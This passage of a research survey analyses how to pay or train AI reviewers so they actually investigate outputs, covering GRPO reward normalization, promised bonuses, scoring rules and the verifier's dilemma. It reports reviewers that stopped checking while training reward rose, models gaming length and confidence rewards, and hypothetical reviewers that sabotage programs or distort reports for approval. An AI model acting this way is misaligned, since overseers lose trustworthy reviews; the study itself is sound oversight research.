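Even the ratio stops mattering when every attempt in a group is equally accurate. Lin and colleagues consider a group of 12 right answers, one of which incurs a small extra cost. That answer has an advantage of −3.32, however small the cost. By comparison, a wrong answer in a group where half the answers are right has an advantage of only −1.

This is a serious problem for reviewers because most outputs are sound, with only one in ten flawed in the running example. Suppose half of the attempts investigate and are always right, the other half approve without reading, and investigating carries a penalty *e*. On a flawed output, the attempts that investigate have an advantage of 1. On a sound output, every verdict is right, so the attempts differ only in the penalty, and those that investigate have an advantage of −1. The average advantage of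 investigating is therefore 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, whatever the value of *e*. GRPO would train the reviewer not to investigate, even though investigating raises the average reward whenever *e* is below 0.1. With no penalty, sound outputs would have no effect on training, and flawed ones would reinforce investigation.

Chang and colleagues show algebraically that *β* cancels out when all the answers in a group are right. In their GRPO runs, however, the smaller of two *β* values gave 4.0% higher accuracy and shortened responses slightly less, presumably because many groups contained both right and wrong answers.

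Groups in which every attempt fails have the same weakness. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) shows that the weight on a small additional reward can become irrelevant in these groups. If a flaw is too subtle for any attempt to find, a length penalty would then favour the attempt that stopped investigating soonest.

Dividing by the standard deviation also hides differences in stakes between outputs. If the penalty for missing a flaw is 100 in one program and 1 in another, the advantages can be identical. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes how this step cancels deliberate differences in reward scale between tasks. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that with only two attempts per group, the advantages show only which reward was larger.

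One remedy is to subtract the group's mean without dividing by its standard deviation. In the example, the average advantage of investigating becomes (0.1 − *e*)/2, which is positive exactly when investigation is worth its penalty. Lin and colleagues divide by a single number for the whole training batch, which also preserves the ratios. Chang and colleagues instead train only on groups that contain both right and wrong answers. In the example, this would discard every sound output, so training would reinforce investigation at any penalty below 1, even though investigation is worth only 0.1.

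Other designs change when the penalty applies. *SAAS* (2026), which trains a search agent, applies its search penalty only to fully correct answers, so the agent learns to search before training discourages searching. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) multiplies its length term by the task reward, with a similar effect. Neither change would help the reviewer in the example, because its careful approvals of sound outputs are correct and would still incur the penalty.

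*One Policy, Any Budget* (2026) deliberately lets the cost of searching dominate once an agent answers a question reliably. That makes sense if the agent knows the answer without searching. But if a reviewer approves a sound program without reading it, the correct verdict does not show that reading was unnecessary.

### Reviewers that stopped checking

In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) observed a reviewer becoming less diligent in this way. They trained a model to judge programs written for coding competitions, 85% of which were faulty. When the reward depended only on the verdict, the model's tool calls fell from 4.9 per review to fewer than one. Its training reward rose, but its accuracy on a separate set of programs stayed between 56% and 58%.

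They then shifted most of the reward for faulty programs to inputs that demonstrably broke them. A constant length penalty still cut the typical number of steps from 10 to 7 and the share of faulty programs that the reviewer broke from 62.3% to 59.1%. In the final version, they apply the penalty only to unusually long attempts that succeed on tasks where success is common, and they switch it off for part of the training. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports greater damage from a harsher rule, in which rewarding the shortest reasoning reduced its length to zero.

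Rewarding visible effort doesn't solve the problem by itself. In *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks*, Dong, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer yes-or-no questions about content quality and safety at Netflix. They compared several rewards on one small model, Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives the results for one task. The score runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to the "yes" and "no" cases.

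| Reward | Score | Approximate length, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.805 | 300 |
| Right verdict only | 0.749 | 170 |
| Right verdict, plus a bonus for length | 0.210 | 8,192 |
| Right verdict, minus a penalty for falling short of a target length | 0.760 | 990 |
| Right verdict, plus a length bonus up to a target for right verdicts only | 0.851 | 980 |

The model repeated nonsense until it reached the maximum length when the length bonus was unlimited, and it wrote coherent filler and then guessed when short responses were penalized. Longer responses improved the verdicts only when the bonus depended on a correct verdict. *LexiHorizon* (2026) uses a similar rule for a search agent. It increases the accuracy reward by 0.5% for each tool call, up to 15%, so an answer that earns no accuracy reward gets no bonus.

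Training on verdicts does not always have this effect. Another small model, Mistral-7B, improved on all four Netflix tasks when Dong and colleagues rewarded only its verdicts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 learned to check and correct its own work from a reward for right answers in mathematics and coding. Some of the difference is probably because a guess often gets a yes-or-no verdict right but rarely solves a mathematics problem.

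Lin and colleagues change the task so that guessing earns less reward. Their models answer questions about very large photographs and can zoom in on details. Each training set asks the same question about up to three versions of a photograph that differ in one small object, such as a telephone that becomes a calculator. A model that always gives the same answer can be right about only one version. The training method compares attempts within each version and gives right answers more weight when the model also gets the other versions right. Models trained this way answered 63.3% of sets entirely correctly, compared with 59.3% for ordinary GRPO on the same data. A reviewer could be trained similarly on sound and flawed versions of the same program.

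### Promises to a deployed model

Rewards no longer change a model once its training is finished, but an operator can still promise it payment in its instructions. A social media post in late 2023 suggested that offering a tip improved a model's answers. *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024) included promised tips of $1 to $1,000 in its tests of ChatGPT and Llama 2.

Belotti and colleagues tested a promise of $0.50 per right answer on their 23 models, with 20 attempts at each of the eight tasks. Average accuracy was 68.6% with the promise and 68.1% when the prompt said there would be no payment. When the prompt also told the model that it was a human participant, accuracy was 68.6% in both cases. They conclude that a model has no effort to adjust, because each query triggers a fixed computation. However, they used high reasoning effort for the models that had an adjustable setting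 and capped responses at 2,048 tokens, which left little room for extra work.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) gives better evidence on this point. Seven models chose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another. Their choices were consistent enough that a ranking fitted to them predicted 94% of further choices. The models then entered a supposed competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. The entries were essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations. Three AI judges, who did not see the promises, compared each model's entries for outcomes it had ranked high with its entries for outcomes it had ranked low.

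The entries written for preferred outcomes won 51.2% of the decided comparisons, which is no better than chance. Entries written after a direct appeal to work hard won 76.8% of comparisons against entries from the same prompt without the appeal. So the models could do better work, but the promise of something they had said they preferred didn't lead them to do it. Consequences did sometimes matter, since entries tied to a harmful cause won only 40.5% of comparisons against entries with no stated consequence. The experiment used only writing tasks, and the appeals also made the English texts longer, so it is only indirect evidence about how thoroughly a model would investigate.

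In Su's experiment, the promise was a message to the agent that its "bonus and continued employment" depended on success. With everything else fixed, the success rate was 90.0% without the message and 86.7% with it, a difference well within chance. The test is weak because success was already 100% on three of the four kinds of task, so only the 15 scheduling tasks had room to improve. The policy that raised success used a stronger model for valuable tasks, more than doubled its reasoning budget and allowed a second attempt after a failure.

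Su argues that a promise in a prompt is not yet an incentive. The operator must be able to set the quantity on offer and the agent must see it before acting. It must depend on verified results, and it must change what the agent can do or what it receives. Su proposes six measures of whether an arrangement works:

- *return on investment*: the value of successful work divided by its cost
- *incentive elasticity*: the percentage change in that return for a 1% change in one term of the arrangement
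- *motivation half-life*: how many tasks it takes for half of a temporary rise in effort to fade
- *incentive-compatibility gap*: the claimed success rate minus the verified one
- *gaming rate*: the share of claimed successes that are false
- *identity-policy stability*: how little the agent's behaviour changes when, for example, its memory is reset

Elasticity is the most useful of these for an overseer. Su proposes measuring it by changing the terms for a random sample of tasks. If a higher bonus leaves the number of detected flaws unchanged, it is not working as an incentive. Su's own elasticities come from a simulation that assumes agents respond to payment, so they are not evidence about real models. In the experiment with real models, the gaming rate never exceeded 2%.

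Return on investment can mislead because it rises when spending falls, as well as when results improve. In the worked example, approving everything unread yields 8 at no cost, an infinite return, while investigating yields 18 at a cost of 1. Investigating is still better for the overseer and reviewer together, because it leaves 17 after costs instead of 8.

### AI systems as bidders

In auction experiments, the prompt usually states what the object is worth to the model and tells it to maximise profit. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in seven auction settings. It measured the average distance between actual and theoretically correct bids, as a percentage of the average correct bid. For people, it estimated this distance from published experiments as 5.6% in a second-price auction and 24.8% in a first-price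 auction with independent private values.

GPT-5-mini, the only one of the five models that reasons at length before bidding, made almost exactly the right bids in the private-value auctions where its bids were usable. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash made larger errors in first-price than in second-price auctions, as people do. But people tend to bid too much in second-price auctions, while GPT-4o and Gemini tended to bid too little. The small model Llama-3-8B made errors several times larger than people's. In common-value auctions, all five models suffered more under first-price than second-price rules from the *winner's curse*, in which the most optimistic bidder wins and overpays.

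The models also responded to other rule changes. In a simulated online marketplace, 63% of decisive bids came in the last scheduled period when the auction had a fixed end, compared with 7% when late bids extended the auction. People showed the same pattern on eBay and Amazon.

*InfoBid* (Yin, 2025) varied what ten GPT-4o bidders knew about their own values in a second-price auction. Their bids became less truthful when they learned only that they ranked high or low, and more stable when they also learned the average value in their group. The seller earned most by pooling the highest values and telling bidders that average, which is broadly what theory predicts.

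These experiments show that models can follow the logic of stated rules when told to pursue a profit. They do not test the auction results that matter most for reviewers, because no bidder could pay to learn more before bidding. In Persico's theory, a bidder should investigate more in a first-price auction, but a model might bid correctly in one without investigating more.

### Whether a reviewer has to care about payment

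One objection is that a trained reviewer may have no use for money, no dislike of work and no preference about payment. Zhou and Ackerman's results make this harder to dismiss, since even the preferences their models consistently expressed did not affect the quality of the models' work. The usual reply is that the theory only requires the reviewer's behaviour to respond to the payment rule. Su takes this view, claiming only that an agent can behave as if it valued future rewards, whether or not it feels anything.

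The reply works for a company, whose staff can adjust the model and its budget. It also works for training, where selection plays the role that preference plays in a person. But the model's behaviour follows what the training method reinforces, and under GRPO that can differ from what earns the highest reward after penalties, as the example with rare flaws showed.

For a deployed model the reply is much weaker, because the model's behaviour, on the evidence so far, does not respond to promised payments. The model behaves as it was trained to, and raising the promised bonus from 10 to 20 will probably change nothing. A developer could try to train the model to respond by varying the stated payments and costs and rewarding it accordingly. The reviewer might then learn to investigate further when the stated bonus is larger. The stated bonus would work as an instruction about how much compute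 to use, even if nobody ever paid it.

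## Paying for accuracy when the truth comes out later

An overseer that receives a verdict of "sound" can't tell whether the reviewer is 91% or 99.9% sure. If the overseer will eventually learn the truth about every output, including the ones it rejected, it can instead ask for a probability and pay according to how well that probability matched the truth. Such payments can reward unobserved investigation, though some payment rules reward it far more than others.

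### How a scoring rule pays for investigation

Suppose the reviewer reports a probability *r* that the output is flawed, and let *x* be 1 if the output later proves flawed and 0 if it proves sound. A *proper scoring rule* is a payment *S*(*r*, *x*) under which stating one's true probability maximises expected payment. The best-known example is the quadratic rule, or Brier score, which pays 1 − (*x* − *r*)². A reviewer that believes the probability is *q* and reports *r* expects

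1 − *q*(1 − *q*) − (*r* − *q*)².

The last term is what a false report costs. A reviewer that believes 0.1 and reports 0.3 gives up 0.04 on average.

For any fixed report, the expected payment is a straight line in *q*. A truthful reviewer is always on the highest line available at its belief, so its expected payment, *G*(*q*), traces the upper edge of all the lines. That edge can bend upwards but never downwards, which makes *G* a convex function. Savage proved in 1971 that the reverse holds too, since any convex *G* yields a proper scoring rule through

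*S*(*r*, *x*) = *G*(*r*) + *G*′(*r*)(*x* − *r*).

Choosing a scoring rule therefore amounts to choosing a convex curve.

Let *m* be the flaw rate that everyone expects beforehand. A reviewer that doesn't investigate reports *m* and expects *G*(*m*). Investigation moves its belief up or down to some *q*, with *m* as the average. If investigating costs *c*, it is worthwhile when

(average of *G*(*q*)) − *G*(*m*) ≥ *c*.

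*Optimal Scoring Rule Design* (Chen and Yu, 2021) calls the left-hand side the *information gain*. It is zero wherever *G* is straight, so a flat fee, whose *G* is straight everywhere, buys no investigation. Honesty only requires that *G* never bends downwards, but the information gain depends on how much *G* bends between the beliefs that an investigation produces. Two rules can therefore both meet the honesty requirement and buy very different amounts of work.

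Doubling every payment doubles the gain from investigating, so payment rules can be compared fairly only if payments are capped. Suppose all payments lie between 0 and 1 and investigating always reveals the truth. Under the quadratic rule, a reviewer who investigates earns 1 for certain and one who doesn't expects 1 − *m*(1 − *m*), so the gain is *m*(1 − *m*).

Li, Hartline and colleagues (2022), in *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, looked for the rule with the largest gain when the reviewer makes a single yes-or-no choice about whether to investigate. The answer is a *V-shaped* rule, whose *G* consists of two straight lines that meet at *m*. Its gain is

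(average of max(*q* − *m*, 0)) / max(*m*, 1 − *m*),

which for a perfect investigation is the smaller of *m* and 1 − *m*.

No other rule does better. Any convex *G* can be replaced with two straight lines connecting its values at 0, *m* and 1. A convex curve never rises above such lines, so the new *G* is at least as high at every belief and exactly as high at *m*. The gain therefore can't fall, and the payments stay within their limits.

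In the running example, where one output in ten is flawed and investigating costs 1, the gains are 0.09 for the quadratic rule and 0.10 for the V-shaped rule. The largest payment must therefore be about 11 times the cost of investigating under the quadratic rule and 10 times under the V-shaped rule. Both multiples grow without limit as flaws become rare.

The V-shaped rule, scaled to a cap of 10, pays 10 if the reviewer put the probability of a flaw above 0.1 and the output proves flawed, 1.11 if the reviewer put it below 0.1 and the output proves sound, and nothing otherwise. Xia's analysis gave the same payments for a plain verdict checked against perfectly accurate evidence.

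The two rules differ much more in average cost. Under the quadratic rule, a careful reviewer earns the full 11.1 on every output, which is more than the 10 the information is worth to the overseer. Under the V-shaped rule, it earns an average of 2. *Contracts with Information Acquisition, via Scoring Rules* (Papireddygari and Waggoner, 2022) proves that a rule of this shape has the lowest average payment of any rule that never charges the reviewer. Under this rule, the reviewer names an outcome and, if right, receives an amount inversely proportional to that outcome's prior probability.

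Their result covers any number of outcomes, and distinguishing more of them lowers the average payment. Suppose 90% of outputs are sound, 8% have an ordinary bug and 2% have a security hole, and that the later evidence shows which. The cheapest payments are then 0.56, 6.25 and 25. They average 1.5 instead of 2 because a reviewer that guesses is right less often, but the maximum payment is larger.

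### Weak investigations and uncertain priors

The V-shaped rule has a modest advantage when investigation is conclusive and a large one when it is not. The table gives the information gain under each rule, with payments between 0 and 1.

| Prior flaw rate | What investigation does | Quadratic rule | V-shaped rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Reveals the truth | 0.090 | 0.100 |
| 0.1 | Catches 60% of flaws, with no false alarms | 0.052 | 0.060 |
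| 0.1 | Moves the belief to 0.05 or 0.15 | 0.0025 | 0.028 |
| 0.5 | Reveals the truth | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | Moves the belief to 0.45 or 0.55 | 0.0025 | 0.050 |

In the last row, the quadratic rule's gain is the square of the V-shaped rule's. Li and colleagues prove that it is never lower than that. The quadratic rule gains less because its curve bends equally everywhere, so little of the bend lies between 0.45 and 0.55. The V-shaped rule's curve bends only at the prior, and every useful investigation can move the reviewer's belief to either side of that point.

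This resembles Shi's finding that a buyer has the most reason to learn when the price is close to the average value. A V-shaped rule in effect offers the reviewer a bet on "flawed" and a bet on "sound", at odds that make the two equally attractive if it knows only the prior. Li and colleagues show that the link with auctions is exact, since every bounded scoring rule corresponds to a selling procedure in which the report determines how much the reviewer buys and what it pays.

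The overseer has to know the flaw rate to put the bend in the right place. If it believes the rate is 0.2 when it is 0.1, an investigation that moves the reviewer's belief to 0.05 or 0.15 earns the reviewer nothing extra, because both beliefs lie on the same straight line. A perfect investigation still has a gain of 0.10. If the overseer instead believes the rate is 0.05, that gain falls to 0.047. Li and colleagues find that estimating the rate from past samples loses little on average. For an overseer that knows nothing about the rate, they prove only that the quadratic rule's worst case is within a factor of 32 of the best possible.

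The V-shaped rule also has the drawback of paying the same for a report of 0.15 as for one of 0.99. The overseer in the example should accept any output whose chance of being flawed is below one sixth, so it would treat those two reports differently. Truthful reporting is still a best choice for the reviewer, but no longer the only one. Mixing in a small share of the quadratic rule makes truthful reporting the only best choice and only slightly weakens the incentive to investigate.

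When an output has many parts, the overseer must also decide how to score the review as a whole. Li and colleagues began with students who grade each other's work on several criteria, where the natural method is to average the scores across criteria. Suppose a program has ten parts, each as likely to be flawed as sound, and investigating reveals the truth about each part with probability 0.1. If the overseer averages ten V-shaped scores, the gain from investigating is 0.05. If the reviewer can instead choose, after investigating, the one part on which it will be scored, the gain is 0.33, because there is a 65% chance that it has learned the truth about at least one part. However, a reviewer that can study the parts separately could stop as soon as it was sure of one. Li and colleagues cite later work that deals with this by requiring several correct predictions instead of one.

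### When the reviewer chooses how much to learn

Most reviewers can choose how much to investigate, not just whether to. *Optimal Forecasting Incentives* (Osband, 1989) studies a forecaster who predicts the average of an uncertain quantity and can refine the forecast at a constant cost per unit of precision, where precision is one divided by the variance of the error. The planner can verify neither the cost nor the precision. Li and colleagues describe the best rule in this setting as quadratic.

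For example, a reviewer might predict how many hours of repair a program needs, and lose *b* times the square of the error in hours. If precision *t* (the inverse of the variance) costs the reviewer *kt*, the reviewer minimises the expected total loss, *b*/*t* + *kt*, by choosing *t* = √(*b*/*k*). The variance is then √(*k*/*b*), so the overseer must quadruple *b* to halve it. Osband also considered forecasters of unknown skill. Offering them a choice of contracts that reveals their skill tends to be worth much less than making them compete.

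The quadratic rule is no longer the best choice if payments are capped. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) cites recent work finding that, under a cap, the most precise estimates come from a rule that pays the whole budget if the report is close enough to the truth and nothing otherwise.

A reviewer may also decide as it goes along whether to continue. *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* (Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg, 2021) models an expert who predicts whether a biased coin will land heads, and who can first flip it any number of times at a cost of *c* per flip. At the start, every bias is equally likely. A reviewer is in the same position if it runs random tests on a program and must predict whether one more test will fail. After *k* failures in *n* tests, it should estimate the probability that the next test fails as (*k* + 1)/(*n*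 + 2).

If the true failure rate is *p*, one more test raises the expected payment by about *p*(1 − *p*)*G*″(*p*)/(2*n*²), where *G*″ measures how sharply *G* bends. The reviewer stops when this falls below *c*, which happens after about

*n* = √(*p*(1 − *p*)*G*″(*p*) / (2*c*))

tests. Suppose the overseer scales the quadratic rule so that a reviewer with no information expects nothing and a perfectly informed one earns 1 on average, which makes *G*″ equal to 24. At a cost of 0.0003 per test, the reviewer runs about 100 tests on a program that fails half of them and about 60 on one that fails a tenth of them.

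The typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of tests, and the number of tests grows with the square root of the stakes, so the overseer must pay sixteen times as much to halve the error. Neyman and colleagues derive an index that ranks rules by their average error when tests are cheap, and they find the unique best rule. Its curve bends most sharply at probabilities near 0 and 1. By their formula, the average error is about 3% larger than under this rule if the overseer uses a logarithmic rule, which pays according to the logarithm of the probability that the reviewer gave to what happened, and about 11% larger if the overseer uses the quadratic rule.

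The V-shaped rule would do badly here. Once the reviewer's belief was clearly on one side of the prior, *G* would be straight around it, so further tests would earn almost nothing. An overseer that only needs the reviewer to start should concentrate the bend at the prior, while one that wants it to keep testing should spread the bend out.

### When the overseer does not know the reviewer's abilities

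The V-shaped rule has the largest gain for every kind of one-step investigation, but the overseer still has to know that gain to set the size of the payments. Chen and Yu consider an overseer that knows only a list of things the investigation might reveal, and wants to maximize the gain in the worst case on that list. If the list is finite, a computer can efficiently find the best *G*, which consists of straight pieces. When the reviewer can keep refining its prediction indefinitely, smooth rules do better. The quadratic rule is best when further evidence moves beliefs less and less in every direction, and the logarithmic rule is best when the evidence consists of repeated yes-or-no samples.

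They limit the average payment to a truthful reviewer rather than each payment. In the running example, the best rule then has a *G* that falls from 1 to 0 at the prior and rises back to 1. It pays the reviewer 1 for a correct report and charges it 9 for passing a flawed output and 0.11 for condemning a sound one. These are the fee and two bonds from the earlier discussion of warranties. With the same maximum payment, limited liability reduces the gain from 1 to 0.10, making the incentive ten times weaker.

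An overseer that uses the same reviewer many times could learn the right payments by trial and error. *Learning to Incentivize Information Acquisition* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives a method for doing this when the reviewer can choose among several levels of effort and the overseer doesn't know what each level costs or reveals. The overseer announces a payment rule, watches the response, and looks for rules at which the reviewer switches from one level to another. At a switching point, the difference in expected payment between the two levels equals the difference in their cost. In the running example, a reviewer on the V-shaped rule starts to investigate when the cap reaches 10, so the overseer can infer that investigating costs 1.

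Over *T* rounds, the total shortfall from the best rule grows in proportion to *T*^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors. The shortfall per round therefore falls about tenfold when the number of rounds rises a thousandfold. For each level of effort, the method must start with a rule known to produce it. Chen and colleagues prove that without these rules, any method can have a total shortfall that grows in proportion to *T*, because the payments that produce the desired effort may occupy a tiny part of the range.

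The overseer in their model also sees which level of effort the reviewer chose, and Chen and colleagues say that learning the rule without observing effort generally remains hard. They also assume that the reviewer looks only one round ahead, but a company selling reviews might refuse to work at low prices for a while to make its costs look higher. *Provably Efficient Algorithm for Best Scoring Rule Identification* (2025) studies the related task of identifying the best rule in this kind of repeated setting.

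### Reviewers with a hand in the outcome

So far we have assumed that the reviewer can predict the truth but not change it. Many AI systems that review a program can also edit it, and a scoring rule may then reward the wrong edit. Suppose a program is equally likely to be flawed or sound, and the overseer pays by the quadratic rule with a cap of 20. An honest report of 0.5 earns 15 on average. The reviewer can raise this to 20 by repairing the program so that it is certainly sound, or by sabotaging it so that it is certainly flawed. If the repair costs 3 and the sabotage costs nothing, the reviewer does better by sabotaging the program and reporting that it is flawed.

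Papireddygari and Waggoner analyse this combination of hidden learning and hidden action. In one of their examples, a television producer can commission audience research before choosing between two scripts, but the company paying for the show cannot observe whether the producer does so. The company offers a menu of contracts, and the producer picks one after doing the research. The choice reveals what the producer believes, so any such menu is equivalent to a proper scoring rule. The overseer must then find the cheapest convex *G* that makes the whole plan, such as investigating and then repairing whatever turns up, the reviewer's best option. Papireddygari and Waggoner show how to do this with a linear program. In the example with sabotage, *G* would have to be higher at "certainly sound" than at "certainly flawed".

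A reviewer may also want the overseer to accept the output, for instance because the company that supplies the reviewer also sold the output. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) studies a report that determines both a score and an approval. It proves that if perfect screening is possible, the overseer's best approval rule always gives some reviewers a reason to distort their reports. The distortion is predictable, so the overseer can allow for it by adjusting the approval threshold.

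In the running example, the overseer should accept outputs whose chance of being flawed is below 16.7%. Suppose the quadratic rule has a cap of *B*, and approval is worth 0.01*B* to the reviewer. Misreporting by 10 percentage points costs the reviewer 0.01*B*, as much as approval is worth, so the overseer should set the cutoff 10 points lower and accept only reports of 6.7% or less. A reviewer that believes the chance is 15% will report 6.7% to get approval, at a cost of about 0.007*B*. One that believes it is 20% would lose 0.018*B* by reporting 6.7%, so it reports honestly and the overseer rejects the output. The overseer makes the same decisions as it would with honest reports, and the incentive to investigate stays at about 0.09*B*.

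This requires the overseer to know how much approval is worth to the reviewer, and it fails once that value exceeds 0.028*B*. Above that limit, a reviewer with a belief just above 16.7% would rather report zero than accept a rejection, and no bar separates good outputs from bad ones. With a cap of 11.1, the limit is 0.31, less than a third of the cost of an investigation.

### Risk-averse reviewers

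The quadratic rule is truthful only for a reviewer that cares solely about its average payment. Liu and Saona give the example of an analyst who is 75% sure that a project will succeed and can be paid at most 100. An honest forecast pays 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, for an average of 81.25. A forecast of 50% pays 75 either way, so an analyst who dislikes risk enough will prefer it.

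Their model measures dislike of risk with a coefficient *θ*, and values a random payment *Z* at

−(1/*θ*) log(average of *e*^(−*θZ*)).

Truthful rules still correspond to curves, but the straight lines now represent *e*^(−*θS*) instead of the payment *S*, and the curve bends downwards. The strongest incentive again comes from two straight lines that meet at the prior. The payments depend only on the prior and *θ*, so the overseer does not need to know what the investigation will reveal.

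Risk aversion can make the incentive stronger or weaker. In Liu and Saona's example, a project is as likely to succeed as to fail, and research raises the chance of predicting the result from 50% to 75%. The overseer pays 1 for a correct prediction and nothing for a wrong one. The research is worth 0.25 to a risk-neutral analyst and 0.263 to one whose risk aversion, *θ*, is about 0.69. Its value approaches zero as *θ* grows without limit, because an extremely cautious analyst considers only the worst case, which pays nothing with or without research.

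Their formulas also distinguish between rules that are equally good for a risk-neutral reviewer. In the running example, payments are between 0 and 1, and the reviewer is assumed to accept 0.38 for certain in place of an even chance of 1 or nothing (*θ* = 1). One truthful rule pays 0.07 for correctly passing a sound output, 1 for correctly condemning a flawed one, and nothing for a mistake. A perfect investigation is then worth 0.07 to the reviewer. The optimal rule pays 1 for any correct report, nothing for passing a flawed output, and 0.83 for condemning a sound one. This raises the value of investigation to 0.16, because a reviewer that doesn't investigate runs a 10% risk of losing its payment. For a risk-neutral reviewer, investigation would be worth 0.10 under both corresponding rules.

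The stronger incentive is expensive because a careful reviewer collects the maximum every time. It also depends on the investigation being conclusive, since a reviewer left with some doubt still bears some risk after doing the work.

An overseer that doesn't know how risk-averse a reviewer is has few payment rules to choose from. Liu and Saona prove that, apart from reports of complete certainty, the only rules that make pay depend on the report and still elicit the truth at every degree of risk aversion are those where the reviewer says which outcome is more likely and gets a fixed bonus if that outcome occurs. In the running example, this is the bonus for any correct verdict, which costs as much as the information is worth.

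### Scoring rules as training rewards

A developer can use a scoring rule as the reward in training, where a large average reward costs nothing. The main example is a method called RLCR, from Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. The model answers a question and states its confidence *q* that the answer is right. Its reward is

*R* = *y* − (*q* − *y*)²,

where *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer is right with probability *p*, an honest model expects *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*². This rises with *p*, so the model does best to give the answer most likely to be right and to state its true confidence.

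The logarithmic rule would not work in place of the quadratic one. A model that was 50% sure of its best answer would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 for giving it. It could get 0 by giving an answer it knew was wrong and stating zero confidence. Damani and colleagues warn that rewarding calibration alone encourages the same trick. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) documents models gaming confidence rewards on practical datasets.

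Damani and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on questions that require facts from two paragraphs. They had removed one or both paragraphs from many of the questions. The *calibration error* in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers. "Analysis" means they prompted the model to reason about its uncertainty before stating its confidence.

| Training reward | Analysis | Accuracy | Calibration error | Average squared error of confidence | Tokens |
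|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer only | No | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 92 |
| Right answer only | Yes | 62.3% | 0.34 | 0.35 | 224 |
| Right answer and score | No | 61.7% | 0.09 | 0.23 | 113 |
| Right answer and score | Yes | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 249 |

The scoring rule made the model much better calibrated, but there is no sign that it made the model investigate more. Accuracy did not rise, and most of the additional tokens went into analyzing uncertainty. A model that always stated a confidence of 62% would have an average squared error of 0.24, so most of the improvement from 0.37 to 0.21 requires no knowledge about individual questions. The model did learn something about individual questions, since it gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one 69% of the time, compared with 50% after ordinary training.

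The results on mathematics were similar. Accuracy was 72.7% with the scoring rule and 72.9% without it, while calibration error was 0.10 with the rule and 0.26 without it. On six sets of questions unlike the training data, accuracy was 56.2% with the rule and 53.9% without it. Longer analysis does not explain that difference, since accuracy was 56.5% when the model skipped the analysis.

These experiments gave the model little to investigate. It had no tools, the prompt already contained all the available text, and the reward did not penalize effort. The experiments test whether a scoring rule produces honest probabilities, but not whether it would make a reviewer run tests that the reviewer would otherwise skip.

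Most later work also aims at calibration. *RL-ARC* (2026) applies the same reward to the confidence a model expresses in its reasoning as well as in its answer. *ConfTuner* (2025) trains the stated confidence directly on a version of the Brier score, without the trial and error of reinforcement learning. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) explains that this is possible when the developer knows the right answer to every training question, and that direct training then reaches the same optimum as reinforcement learning with less noise. Direct training is enough to teach a reviewer to report honestly what it knows. Teaching it when to run another test still requires trial and error, because the reviewer makes that choice during the investigation and no label gives the right answer.

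In principle, the RLCR reward should encourage investigation. In the running example, a reviewer that approves without reading and honestly states 90% confidence gets an expected reward of 0.9² = 0.81, while one that investigates gets 1. Of the 0.19 gain, 0.10 comes from more correct verdicts and 0.09 from the quadratic rule.

The reward also eases the GRPO problem described earlier, in which even a tiny penalty on effort decided the comparison between attempts on a sound output. With stated confidence, an attempt that investigates a sound output scores 1, and one that approves it unread at 90% confidence scores 0.99. If the penalty is below 0.01, investigating scores higher on both sound and flawed outputs, even after the penalty. If the penalty is between 0.01 and 0.19, GRPO would still train the reviewer not to investigate, although investigating is worth the penalty. Not dividing by the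 standard deviation, the remedy described earlier, would correct this.

The improvement depends on the reviewer reporting its uncertainty when it has been careless. If it approves a sound output without reading it and claims 100% confidence, it also scores 1, and the effort penalty again determines which attempt scores higher. A developer would therefore have to make the reviewer well calibrated, which the experiments show is feasible, before penalizing it for effort.

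## Paying reviewers when flaws are rare

The payments described so far have to grow as flaws become rarer. The bonus of 10 in the running example would have to be 100 if only one output in a hundred were flawed. AI developers are trying to lower the flaw rate, so a payment rule that works today may stop working because the outputs have improved.

### The verifier's dilemma

Computer scientists met this problem on blockchains, which are public ledgers that many computers maintain together. On the Ethereum blockchain, computers called miners competed to add the next block of transactions. They earned a reward for adding a block but nothing for checking one another's transactions. Jain, Saxena and colleagues (2016), in *How to verify computation with a rational network*, explain that a miner could get ahead by skipping transactions that took long to check. They call this the *verifier's dilemma*,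 after earlier work by Luu, Teutsch, Kulkarni and Saxena. Skipping was also risky, because a miner that built on an invalid block wasted its work. Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017), in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, blame the dilemma for a fault that temporarily disrupted the Bitcoin network in July 2015.

*Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves a theorem about this dilemma. An author does some work, and checkers verify it at a cost and report only "success" or "fail". No payment rule can produce an equilibrium in which the author always works honestly and the checkers always check. If the author is always honest, every check ends in "success", so a checker that reports "success" without looking receives the same payment and saves the cost. Unlike the earlier result about paying for the report alone, this one holds even if the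 payment also depends on the truth.

Their second theorem covers authors who cheat occasionally. Suppose a checker earns at most *v*₊ for catching a cheat and *v*₀ when the work passes, checking costs *c*, and a fraction *ε* of the work is dishonest. The checker's best choice is to report "success" without looking whenever

*ε*(*v*₊ − *v*₀) < *c*.

If rewards are fixed, reviewers lose the incentive to check once cheating is rare enough, just as challengers stop looking under a fixed bond. If checking costs 1 and catching a cheat earns 100 more than passing the work, checking loses money on average when fewer than one piece of work in a hundred involves cheating.

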